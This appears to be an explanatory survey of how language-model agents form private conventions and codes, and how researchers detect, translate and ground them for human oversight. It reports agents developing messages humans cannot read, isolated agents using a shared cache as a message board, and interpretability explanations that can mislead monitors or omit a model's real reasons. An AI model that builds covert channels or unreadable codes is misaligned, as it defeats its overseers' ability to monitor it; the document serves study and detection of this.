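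## Conventions that form between agents without training

A team's language can also change while its models stay the same. Suppose a reviewer and a fixer work through a list of patches and share one transcript. On the first patch, the reviewer writes, "The cache returns old entries after a restart, so clear it on startup." The fixer does this and replies that it has fixed the "stale restart" problem. When a similar patch arrives, both messages are in each agent's context. Language models tend to reuse wording from their context, and the full explanation is still there, so the reviewer writes "stale restart again". Ten patches later, the reviewer might write only "SR", and the fixer would still clear the cache.

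"SR" is now a convention, a usage that the agents in a group have settled on. A new fixer with identical weights cannot tell what "SR" means without the transcript. Unlike a code learned in training, the convention exists only in text, so pasting the transcript into another agent's context passes it on. "SR" could not have formed in Imbue's pipeline, because the reviewer and fixer share no conversation. Teams that keep a long transcript or a memory file lack this protection against such conventions.

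### Artificial languages kept in a prompt

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) studied a language that existed only in the prompts of Llama 3 70B. The language named 27 pictures, which the prompts described in words. Each picture showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes, in one of three colours. The names started as random syllables, such as "watopo" and "nafa", and each agent's prompt listed 15 pictures with their names.

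The agents first wrote out the names and got only 45% of them right, even though the prompt contained the correct names. These errors gave each agent its own version of the language. Two agents then played a referential game for four rounds of 30 turns, alternating as sender. The prompt left out the name of the current target, so the sender had to make one up from the names of other pictures. Whatever it wrote replaced the old entry, so the vocabulary could change on every turn without any change to the weights.

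Across 15 simulations, the receiver picked the right picture out of five about 70% of the time in the first round and about 75% later, an increase that was not statistically significant. (Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, although the paper gives 25%.) The names became more systematic, with similar pictures getting similar names. In the most systematic language, "pepi" stood for two copies, "pitite" for three, and "ginu" for one of the shapes. "Ginupepi" named two copies of that shape in any of the three colours. A name that leaves out colour still identifies the right picture when no other candidate has the same shape and number, so the agents could do fairly well without naming colour.

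Kouwenhoven and colleagues also passed languages down six chains of eight generations, each time giving new agents part of the most systematic vocabulary from the generation before. The languages became easier for the model to learn, and after a single generation agents reproduced the names they inherited far more accurately. They did not communicate any better, and the number of different names for the 27 pictures fell from about 19 to about 14, so more pictures shared a name. The names also grew longer, whereas people in similar experiments usually shorten theirs. Nothing in the game penalised length, and the vocabulary fitted easily into the model's context. A reviewer would probably write "SR" only if it had some reason to be brief.

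### New words under tight limits

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) supplied such a reason by limiting message length. Its agents, which process both images and text, played referential games in which both players saw the same ten images. The images were flags, everyday photographs, or computer-generated scenes of geometric objects. In the first condition, the sender could use ordinary language and was not asked to invent anything.

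When limited to one word, three of the four models made up words. The table shows how often they did so and how often the receiver, a copy of the same model, found the target over 300 rounds.

| Model | New words: flags | New words: photos | New words: geometric scenes | Success: flags | Success: photos | Success: geometric scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 14% | 64% | 78% | 91% | 50% |
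| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 5% | 0% | 67% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 82% | 51% |
| Pixtral | 75% | 62% | 55% | 9% | 14% | 11% |

A high rate of new words is poor evidence that agents have a working code. Pixtral invented the most words on flags and photos, but its receivers did about as well as chance. Qwen2-VL invented none and did about as well as GPT-4o on geometric scenes.

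Some of GPT-4o's new words must have worked, however. Even if every ordinary word had led the receiver to the right flag, those 54% of messages would leave 24 points of the 78% success rate to explain, so the receiver must have picked the right flag after at least 52% of the invented words. The two agents had no history together and no shared list of words, but some inventions probably needed neither. GPT-4o called two of the photographs "Laptopcat" and "Surfdog", which count as new words because no dictionary lists them, but a person would understand them at once. "Blorple", which it used for a flag, has no such obvious meaning.

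With a limit of two words, every model except Pixtral almost stopped inventing words, and Pixtral's rate of invention fell to 12% on flags. When the researchers told GPT-4o to devise a concise language for the images, it used new words under every length limit. On flags, it reached 89% success with messages of about ten characters, compared with 79% in ordinary language.

An uninformed receiver, which read these messages as ordinary English, succeeded less often, by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and 30 to 40 on geometric scenes. It could therefore follow much of the flag code. But this receiver was a language model, and Carmeli and colleagues report that models often understood the new codes better than people did.

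Agents built on the same model also have an advantage that doesn't come from their conversation. In another condition, the sender used a code meant to be hard for outsiders to follow, and the receiver had to work out its own version from the images alone. Pairs of GPT-4o agents still succeeded in up to 71% of rounds with flags and 60% with photographs, about 30 percentage points more than the best pairs of different models. This gap narrowed when the sender shared its code. A person may be unable to read a team's messages even if a newcomer built on the same model can read them.

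### One name for a whole population

In all of these games, two agents had to agree. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether a group could settle on one convention when its members only met in pairs. They used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a fixed list at the same time. Both earn points if the names match and lose points if they don't. In the main experiments, groups of 24 agents chose among single letters, and each agent remembered only its last few encounters. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a larger group.

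Groups of agents settled on a single name with each of the four models tested, three from the Llama family and one from the Claude family. Some names won much more often than others, even when single agents with no history showed no preference between them. This can happen when agents react differently to experience depending on the name they used. For example, agents might start with A or B equally often, but after a failed match repeat A 60% of the time and B only 40%. A test of first choices would show no bias, but the group would usually settle on A.

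The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the same alternative name whatever their partners did. Once these agents made up a large enough share of a group, the others switched from the established name to theirs. The share needed varied widely with the model and the name the group had started from.

This makes it hard to predict a team's conventions by testing its members separately. Groups of the same model are also not independent samples of what might happen, since a shared bias may lead them all to the same convention. The experiment is less informative about hidden meanings, because the names referred to nothing and an outsider would have fully understood them after watching a few rounds.

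### Languages that outsiders cannot read

The most direct evidence of unreadable codes comes from *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind news reports that language-model agents develop languages humans cannot understand. GlossoGen is a platform for running and replaying such experiments. Schmidt Sciences' post *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), written by three of the researchers, describes its main scenario. A cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. A stranger beside it can see its symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine and has to call a doctor, who cannot see the patient. The Veyru gets worse while they talk, so the agents benefit from saying as much as possible in as little time as possible.

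Over repeated rounds, the agents moved from English to codes with their own vocabulary and grammar. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the project, describes an instruction that began as a full English sentence and had shrunk to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent still understood and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

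According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the codes were compositional, meaning that the agents built messages from reusable parts, and the agents could form new words from existing ones. Three conditions were essential for a new language to appear: pressure to be efficient, a strong model, and a "postmortem" between rounds in which the agents could agree on conventions. The need for efficiency pressure fits the older results, in which Llama 3's names grew longer when length was not penalized, and GPT-4o invented words in ordinary descriptions only when it was limited to one word.

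A new language spread more easily than it formed. Newcomers learned it from seeing it used, and weaker models that could not have invented one could still pick it up. A code may therefore survive after the original agents leave. Even a code described as "incomprehensible" may be learnable by a person with the full record, or a model working for that person, because the record contains examples of its use. The postmortems could also help, since agents that openly agree on a convention may leave a definition of it in the log. A reader who sees only "@D8fB" has neither the examples nor the definition.

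Some developers want codes like this. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) have agents invent, share and merge compact notations for reasoning so that the agents can solve problems with fewer tokens. Reduced readability for humans is then part of the design.

Conventions have also formed outside planned experiments. An investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had used a shared software cache as a message board. They invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files. An English speaker could make a good guess at what both words meant, but not at the exact rules for using them.

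The company Emergence put agents built on several companies' models into simulated towns. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to humans. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes one Google agent as writing, "True kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry". (Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending pottery with gold.) The sentence is grammatical and would probably get a good fluency score. A human reader's confusion doesn't show that it carried a private meaning, because the other agents may not have understood it either. A listener-effect test could settle whether they did.

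Downes also mentions that agents developed less slang when the group included different models. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models can learn a code they could not invent, because mixing models might slow the invention of a code without stopping its spread.

### Stable wording and changing behaviour

Some teams develop lasting arrangements without any visible change in their language. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents a series of programs to rebuild. Each agent had its own task, deadline and budget of credits, but they could run or test anything only on one shared machine. Before each turn on the machine, they declared bids, gave reasons, optionally exchanged private messages, and voted on an order. They kept their memory across up to four tasks.

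The prompts told agents to decide mainly by price, but agents built on recent models added rules of their own. Language models acting as judges found concern for reputation in 30% of rounds with Claude Opus 5, reciprocal favours in 19%, and rule-making in 19%. In one run, an agent proposed settling ties in order of task number, and another agent later applied this as "the board's established tie-break". With GLM-5.3, reciprocity appeared in 18% of rounds and coalitions in 27%, but both disappeared when memory lasted only one round of negotiation.

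Kumar and colleagues looked for a matching change in language and found none. The agents' use of words and three-word sequences stayed very similar across the tasks. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to about 12%. The only other change was that two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, used more of the language of rules and agreements.

This null result is useful but narrow in scope, because it comes from measuring the agents' private reasoning, not the messages they sent each other. An agent can reason in plain English about what "SR" means and then send only "SR".

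The measures are also based on word counts, which don't capture meaning. The share of new vocabulary would probably have stayed high if agents had started to fill their reasoning with new strings like "@D8fB", so its fall to 12% is evidence against that. The fall isn't evidence of a shared code either, because any writer uses up the common words first and has fewer new ones left. But a word's meaning can change while its frequency stays the same. The phrase "the board's established tie-break" consists entirely of ordinary words, yet a newcomer would not know from it that the lowest task number goes first.

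Rare terms are also hard to detect. If one word in every 200 is a code word, replacing it changes only 0.5% of the text, even though that word may determine who gets the machine. A vocabulary measure that stays flat can rule out a wholesale change of wording, but not semantic or pragmatic drift or a small number of private terms.

The agents also had little reason to be brief, because negotiation time did not count towards their deadlines, and their messages often ran to a long paragraph. The findings of *SCARCE* and *GlossoGen* may therefore be compatible, since agents made new rules in ordinary language when talking did not use up their time, but made a new language when it did.

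### Swapping partners in the code-review pipeline

Swapping partners between pairs can also expose conventions that formed without training, and it is easier when the models are frozen. Two agents with the same role in different pairs can be the same model with the same instructions, differing only in the text in their contexts, so the researcher does not need to match separately trained agents for skill.

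Take a version of the code-review pipeline in which each pair keeps its transcript. A test for private conventions could go as follows:

1. The researcher starts 20 reviewer-fixer pairs from the same models and lets each pair work through 50 patches. The pairs never see each other's messages.
2. The researcher saves every agent's full context and stops adding to it, so that later tests cannot teach anyone the code.
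3. Each reviewer comments on a new set of patches with planted faults. The fixer must be unlikely to find the faults alone, or it could repair the code without understanding the comment.
4. The researcher gives each comment to four readers: the reviewer's own fixer, a fixer from another pair, a fresh fixer with no history, and a fresh fixer that has read the first pair's transcript.
5. The same four readers also get a plain comment on each fault, written by a person who knows the answer.
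6. Hidden tests determine whether each repair works.

Suppose the repair rates for comments by pair A's reviewer came out like this:

| Reader | Pair A's comment | Plain comment |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A's fixer | 80% | 82% |
| Pair B's fixer | 50% | 81% |
| Fresh fixer | 48% | 79% |
| Fresh fixer with pair A's transcript | 76% | 80% |

Pair A's fixer does 30 points better than pair B's with the reviewer's own comments, but only 1 point better with plain ones. The other 29 points of the advantage depend on how the reviewer writes. With 200 patches for each figure and independent results, the 29-point estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a real advantage of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

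In the last row, reading the transcript raises the fresh fixer's success from 48% to 76% with pair A's comments, but by only 1 point with plain comments. The fixer therefore mostly lacked knowledge of the pair's convention rather than of the project. If the transcript had made no difference, the researcher would have to look for the convention elsewhere, such as in a memory file.

The researcher should repeat the test in the other direction, with pair B's reviewer and pair A's fixer, and average over many pairs. Each pair may develop its own code or none, so testing ten more pairs is more informative than testing ten times as many patches from one pair. The researcher can then find the term responsible by replacing suspicious expressions with plain words, one at a time. If changing "SR" to "clear the cache on startup" lets the fresh fixer repair the patch, "SR" caused the failure.

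Two results from the earlier experiments suggest how this test could miss a convention. GPT-4o agents partly understood each other's codes with no shared history, so a fresh fixer built on the same model may understand a comment that would puzzle a person. Ashery and colleagues' groups also often settled on the same name independently, and if that happens here, swapping partners would reveal nothing. Using a reader from a different model family, or a human developer, guards against both problems. Results with plain comments will show whether that reader is better or worse at repairing code in general.

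### Following a term through the group

In a larger group, a convention's origin and the extent of its spread matter. One phrase from the Emergence study would be a good one to track. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), an agent running on a Mistral model warned its colleagues that "the ledger remembers", meaning that the group would record what they did and consult it later. Other agents picked up the phrase, and the group used it more than 5,000 times.

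A total like this doesn't show how the phrase spread. For example, in one round in *SCARCE*, three agents had asked for identical time slots. The first wrote to the second that "price is the only meaningful differentiator", and the second later sent the same words to a third agent. The second agent may have copied the phrase, or it may have produced it independently, since all the agents ran on GLM-5.3 and faced the same situation.

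To tell whether agents are copying a phrase from each other or producing it independently, a researcher can log every message with its sender, readers and time, and note when each agent first had the phrase in its context. At each stage, the researcher compares agents that have seen the phrase with agents in similar situations that have not. If 40% of the first group and 2% of the second use the phrase, it is probably spreading from agent to agent. If the figures are 40% and 35%, most of the use comes from the model or the task.

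Agents that have seen a phrase may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the problem they are working on. To rule out these differences as the reason they use the phrase, the researcher restores the state saved before the message arrived, replaces the phrase with a paraphrase, and reruns the group several times. If the second agent still tells the third that price is the only meaningful differentiator, it did not need the first agent's wording.

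Researchers also need to measure a phrase's effect separately from how often it is used. SmarterArticles describes the ledger phrase as becoming "less like a sentence than a stamp". Agents may add the phrase to every message they write and ignore it in the messages they read. A listener-effect test on a sample of early and late uses would show whether the warning ever changed behaviour and whether it kept doing so as it spread. If agents in one part of the town became more honest after reading it and agents in another part did not react, the same words would have a different function in each part.

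### When tests on pairs are not enough

The number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents form 20 ordered pairs of sender and receiver, but 1,200 agents, the number in the message-board incident, form 1,438,800. Testing ten replacement messages for each pair, with ten runs of each, would require about 144 million runs for a single moment. A researcher can test only the pairs that actually exchange messages, or a sample of them, but may then miss rare and important links.

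Testing one message at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose five reviewers all warn a fixer about the same fault, and the fixer acts if it gets at least one warning. Deleting any one warning changes nothing, so each seems to have no influence, but deleting all five would stop the fixer from acting. Committed minorities pose the same problem. Removing one committed agent may not change which convention a group adopts, while removing ten would let the old one survive. Researchers should therefore also change messages in sets, such as every message from one subgroup or every use of one term.

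Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, takes a different approach and looks for coordination in the behaviour of the whole group. One of the tests compares how well the group as a whole predicts its own future with how well its members do separately:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

V is a summary of the group's behavior, such as the total of its members' choices. X is one member's choice, the sum runs over all members, and I is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's state contains more information about its future than the members' separate states contain in total.

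Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1 in every round. In half of all runs their total is always even, and in the other half it is always odd, but the choices are otherwise random. Let V be whether the total is odd. V in one round determines V in the next, so it provides 1 bit of information. A single agent's choice provides no information about the next round's V, so S is 1 bit. The choices of any two agents provide none either, so a test on pairs would find nothing, even though something must be coordinating the three choices.

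Riedl applied the method to a guessing game. Each agent in a group picked a number without being able to message the others, and the group learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Without further instructions, groups showed patterns over time but little alignment between members. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the members differed from each other in stable ways. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their choices complemented each other in ways that served the group's goal. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data to account for small-sample bias.

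Because these agents never exchanged messages, the test detects something other than communication. Shared feedback or a common schedule in the harness can also coordinate a group. A team of coding agents with a positive score may be using a private code, or its members may all be reading the same test results. Only an intervention, such as scrambling the messages and measuring S again, can distinguish these cases.

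The test is also poor at detecting conventions. Suppose the three agents always make the same choice, which stays fixed throughout a run and is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the rest. The group's state again predicts its future perfectly, which contributes 1 bit, but now each member's choice does too. The score is therefore 1 − 3 = −2 bits, even though the agents agree completely. Riedl's test is better suited to finding a division of labour, in which members do different things that fit together. A term that everyone in the group uses the same way is easier to find by bringing in a reader who has never seen it.

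## Checking messages against human language

A reader who has never seen a group's private term can reveal that the term is private, but not what it means. To find that out, someone has to connect the agents' usage to human language. Researchers call this grounding, but they use the word for three different tasks:

- keeping agents' messages close to human language while the agents train
- translating signals that agents already use into human words
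- checking whether a word picks out the same thing for agents and for people

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. For instance, agents can learn to write fluent English that people misread, and a fluent translation of an invented code can be wrong.

### Keeping messages human-like during training

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied language drift with a translation game for two agents. The first agent translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. The researchers first trained both agents to translate using transcripts of TED talks, then trained them further on photo captions that existed in all three languages. In this second stage, they rewarded the first agent when its message made the correct German caption more probable for the second agent. Nothing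 rewarded correct English, so the researchers could measure drift by comparing the first agent's messages with the English captions.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Further training | German output (the task) | English messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Second agent only | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 24.51 | 12.38 |
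| Both agents, plus a fluency reward | 26.88 | 21.63 |
| Both agents, plus fluency and image rewards | 27.87 | 23.65 |

When both agents trained only for the task, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Training only the second agent raised the German score by 6 points and left the English score unchanged, so most of the gain did not require drift.

For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent still produced the German word for "man". In another run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where the human caption had "child". No training text used it that way, so the agents must have settled on this meaning during training.

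Lee and colleagues tried to prevent drift by adding a fluency reward, the log probability that a separate language model gave the message. The first agent's total reward was then

R = log p(German caption | message) + β log p(message)

where β sets the weight of fluency. The first term measures how well the second agent can translate the message, and the second measures how much the message resembles ordinary English. Neither depends on whether the English means the same as the French. Suppose the agents swap "dog" and "cat", so that the first writes "a cat sleeps on the sofa" about a dog and the second translates "cat" as "Hund". The German is right and the English is fluent, so the swap costs the agents almost nothing. Lee and colleagues give a more extreme illustration, in which "democracy is a political system" stands for two elephants and a lion.

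To tie messages to their subject, the researchers added a reward for how well each message matched the photo, as judged by a model trained to pair captions with pictures. Swapping "dog" and "cat" would lower the reward. The English score rose to 23.65, and the researchers no longer found words with switched meanings. The agents without the image reward scored slightly better on fluency, but their messages had less in common with the human captions.

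The repair was only partial. Training the fluency model on photo captions instead of Wikipedia articles also helped, with the English score reaching 25.05 without any image reward. Some of the improvement may come from a closer match to the style of captions. BLEU is also an indirect measure of what people understand, which Lazaridou and colleagues later measured with human receivers.

In this game, keeping the messages closer to English also improved the task score. The agents were small translation networks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a modern language model would face a trade-off between staying close to English and doing well at the task. The method also needs something outside the conversation to compare messages with, such as a photo or a test log.

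### Finding the human phrase that matches a signal

Someone learning to translate between two human languages can study texts that exist in both, but no such texts exist for a code that agents have invented. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) got around this by having people and agents play the same games. They treated a signal and a human phrase as having the same meaning if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

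A listener's belief is a probability for each situation the sender might be in, given the message and whatever the listener can see. It follows from how often the sender uses that message in each situation. The mismatch between an agent's signal z and a human phrase w is

q(z, w) = average D(belief after z ‖ belief after w)

where D is the KL divergence and the average covers the contexts in which the two messages might occur. The best translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

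Take the reviewer that writes "SR" to its fixer. Suppose each patch has one of three equally common faults, and a researcher has counted how often the agent writes "SR" for each fault and how often human reviewers write three ordinary comments:

| Fault | Agent: "SR" | Human: "needs fixing" | Human: "stale cache" | Human: "wrong date" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache is stale after a restart | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
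| Cache is stale after a timeout | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Date parser fails | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

After "SR", a listener who knows the agent's habits should give each of the two cache faults a probability of 50%. "Stale cache" leads to the same belief, so its mismatch is zero. "Needs fixing" leaves all three faults equally likely, a mismatch of log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. "Stale cache" is therefore the best translation. A simpler method would choose the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent writes "SR". That method would pick "needs fixing", even though it doesn't narrow down the fault.

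The counts also show that the reviewer now uses "SR", originally short for "stale restart", for timeouts too.

Andreas and colleagues chose to match messages by the beliefs they cause rather than the actions, because they wanted people to understand the agents and matching by actions can make a translation false. In their example, a sender names one of three shapes and a listener must pull a lever for its size. The sender's language has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's has only "many" and "few", for the number of sides. The hexagon is large and the other many-sided shape is small, so "many" leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. The one shape with few sides is large, so translating "hexagon" as "few" would get the listener to pull the right lever by making it falsely believe that the shape has few sides.

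They also proved a limit on how much this choice can reduce reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the mismatch is at most D nats, and the listener makes the best choice given its beliefs, translation lowers the average reward by no more than √(2D). This guarantee is useful only for very close translations. A mismatch of 0.02 nats allows a loss of up to 0.2, and at 0.5 nats the limit is 1, the largest loss possible.

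The method worked well on referential games with colours and birds, where it beat both random translation and the simpler method based on frequency. It did much worse in a game where two drivers who could not see each other had to avoid a collision. A simulated human listener read a translated message and had to say which of two situations the sending agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time with the method's translations, 50% with random translations and 77% with messages written by people. The method can only translate a signal into a phrase that people used in the game, so a signal with no human equivalent still gets the nearest phrase, however poor the match.

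### Extracting rules from messages

Rule extraction looks for the parts of a message that correspond to particular features of what the sender saw. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates this for referential games. The program groups messages by a feature of the picture, such as the first shape, and finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in all groups, because these cannot distinguish the groups.

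In one experiment, each picture showed two shapes in a spatial relation, such as one above the other. The program found that seven of the ten positions in every message never changed, and it extracted six rules for the other three, such as a pattern that meant both shapes were filled. No rule involved the spatial relation, and Vanderplaetse and colleagues conclude that the messages carried no information about it. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the program only detects symbols that stay constant. If a sender used one symbol 80% of the time for "above" and 20% of the time for "beside", the program would find no rule, but measuring mutual information would show that the symbol conveyed information about the relation.

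The program extracted its clearest rules from the codes for these simple shapes, but receivers using those codes found the right picture only 24% to 36% of the time, depending on how the networks processed images. With photographs, receivers succeeded about 95% of the time, and the program extracted 12 to 25 rules per sender. But for at least one sender, each rule matched a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding", which is closer to a list of memorised messages than to a grammar. The researchers also have to define every feature in advance, so the program cannot find meanings they haven't thought of.

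UniReps' *Neural Babel* takes a more direct approach and trains a network to translate the messages. A sender saw five objects, some selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and summarised the selection in 12 numbers. A receiver used these numbers to judge whether each object belonged to the selection, and was right 99.6% of the time. A translator trained on about 1.4 million examples produced exactly the right rule in 38% of cases and an equivalent one in a further 5%. Only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules, and 71% of those were right or equivalent. Much of the failure therefore occurred because the translator could not write a well-formed three-word rule, not because the message lacked information.

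Language models would not have this problem. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, propose showing a language model example messages with the situations that produced them and asking it to describe the code. They have not tested this, and a fluent description would still need checking.

### Putting internal activity into words

Newer tools use language models to describe another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short English explanation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that explanation alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

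This is much like a referential game, except that the receiver rebuilds the target instead of picking it out. The two models could therefore invent a private code, so the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries and then used a KL penalty to keep the explanations readable.

The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The explanations usually had the right theme but could be wrong about details. If a text mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited an explanation to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", converted the edit into a change in activations, and applied it to the model. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

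Even imperfect explanations can be useful leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, explanations of its activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B guessed facts about writers, such as their age group or native language, more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the writers' own text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to conceal one.

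These successes mostly involve broad themes or a single salient word. An overseer often needs to know whether a specific claim is true, and a good reconstruction does not establish that. Denamganaï (2026) proves this with a relabelling argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "king" and "queen" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions are equally good, but a person reading the explanations would be misled wherever either word appears. Šekrst and Geld (2026) similarly argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it falsely.

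Denamganaï then tested how well explanations help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several false versions with one or two claims changed. A judge ranked these accounts after reading an explanation of the activation. Each result is a gain over the same judge's score with evidence from the wrong conversation. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.56, out of a possible 1, closes 12% of the gap to a perfect score.

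A language model that read the explanations gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation transcript it gained 92% to 100%, so the task was not too hard. Matching an explanation to its conversation was much easier, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Two other tools did not solve the problem. An Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens, which lists the words an activation most strongly promotes, gave at most 7%.

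Denamganaï tested whether a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor explained the poor results by replacing each reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbaliser. For Qwen, the replacement did as well as the original. For Gemma, the original did better, which suggests some private convention, but even the original reconstructor could not reliably tell true explanations from similar false ones.

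Another test used prompts with a hint that sometimes changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the explanations of those activations never mentioned the hint. Someone who used such explanations to check a reviewer agent's stated reasons could therefore miss the real reason even though the activation contained it. These experiments all examined one model at a time, so it is unclear how well the tools would describe latent messages between agents.

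### Building a vocabulary with people

Researchers can put a person in the game instead of translating the code afterwards. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people play the game that Llama 3 had played with itself, in which two players name 27 pictures with invented words. Fifteen pairs were made up of two people, and another fifteen of a person and Llama 3. The researchers told all participants that their partner was human, and 9 of the 15 people paired with Llama 3 believed it.

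Pairs of people found the right picture 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the last. People paired with Llama reached 66%, which was lower than pairs of people or pairs of Llamas, but their accuracy was still rising. A person and a language model can therefore develop a usable vocabulary together, even though they learn words in very different ways.

In a final test, human pairs gave unique names 84% of the time, compared with 62% for pairs of Llama agents, which more often used one name for several pictures. Llama's names were also longer. When a person and Llama played together, the names looked more like those of human pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model is the more flexible partner. The setup may have contributed to the resemblance, since every name a person typed went into Llama's prompt, where the model could copy its style.

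Success in such a game is good evidence that a name is useful to both players, but it may still mean different things to them. Suppose "pufe" means "green" to a person and "triangle" to the model. They will agree whenever the only green picture is also the only triangle. To find the difference, a researcher has to offer a choice between a green circle and a red triangle.

### Giving agents a human word

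Researchers can also send agents a human word and watch what they do. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to hunt prey on a grid while also teaching them, from examples, to describe what they saw. The agents used a small vocabulary to form phrases such as "Prey North". The researchers then put trained agents in an empty grid and sent them these phrases by hand.

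The agents tended to move in the direction the message named. This is a listener-effect test that takes its prediction from the message's ordinary English meaning. The effect of "Prey West" was less clear, because the agents already preferred to go left when they received no message. The measure makes this problem worse, since it divides the probability of an action with the message by its probability without it. A rise from 20% to 30% counts as a 50% increase, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only a 20% increase. Reporting the change in percentage points as well would keep readers from mistaking a strong habit for a failure to understand.

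A shared human vocabulary also helped agents work with partners they had not trained with. When Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from separately trained teams, those using the human vocabulary lost only a moderate amount of performance and did better than those using invented codes. Some of the loss may be unrelated to language, since agents that never communicated also did slightly worse in mixed teams, perhaps because each team had learned its own way of hunting.

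### One message, five readers

Language models already use words like "north" in their ordinary sense, but they can still interpret the same sentence differently. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) gave the same 6,629 questions to five open-weight models from different families. Each model had to identify the kind of answer a question required, choosing from the intended task, a similar but wrong one, and "none of these or unclear". For instance, "Who designed this building?" requires a person's name, not a profession.

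Error rates ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano. Nemotron erred mainly when the right option came last, so much of its excess error had little to do with the questions themselves. Even when the right option came first or second, the worst model made 3.8 times as many errors as the best. Which model was most accurate also varied between sets of questions, so one model's error rate is a poor guide to how another will read a given message.

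The researchers had the models answer the questions in separate runs. In 56% of cases, a model identified the task correctly but gave a wrong answer, and in 1.4% it misidentified the task but answered correctly. A wrong action is therefore weak evidence that a receiver misunderstood the message, because it may not have known the answer. Yang, Deen and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs have a drawback, since seeing a list of possible tasks may change how a model reads the question.

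Rewriting the questions reduced errors from 4.2% to 2.3%, mostly by adding a line that stated what kind of answer to give. Knowing which model would read the message made almost no further difference. For ordinary messages like these, writing more explicitly may help more than adapting to each receiver.

### When agents start from human language

An analyst studying language-model agents can start from the dictionary meanings of their words, but those meanings don't show when the agents have begun to use a word differently. A reader who sees an invented string such as "5261" knows that it needs interpreting, but may assume that "punk" has its usual meaning.

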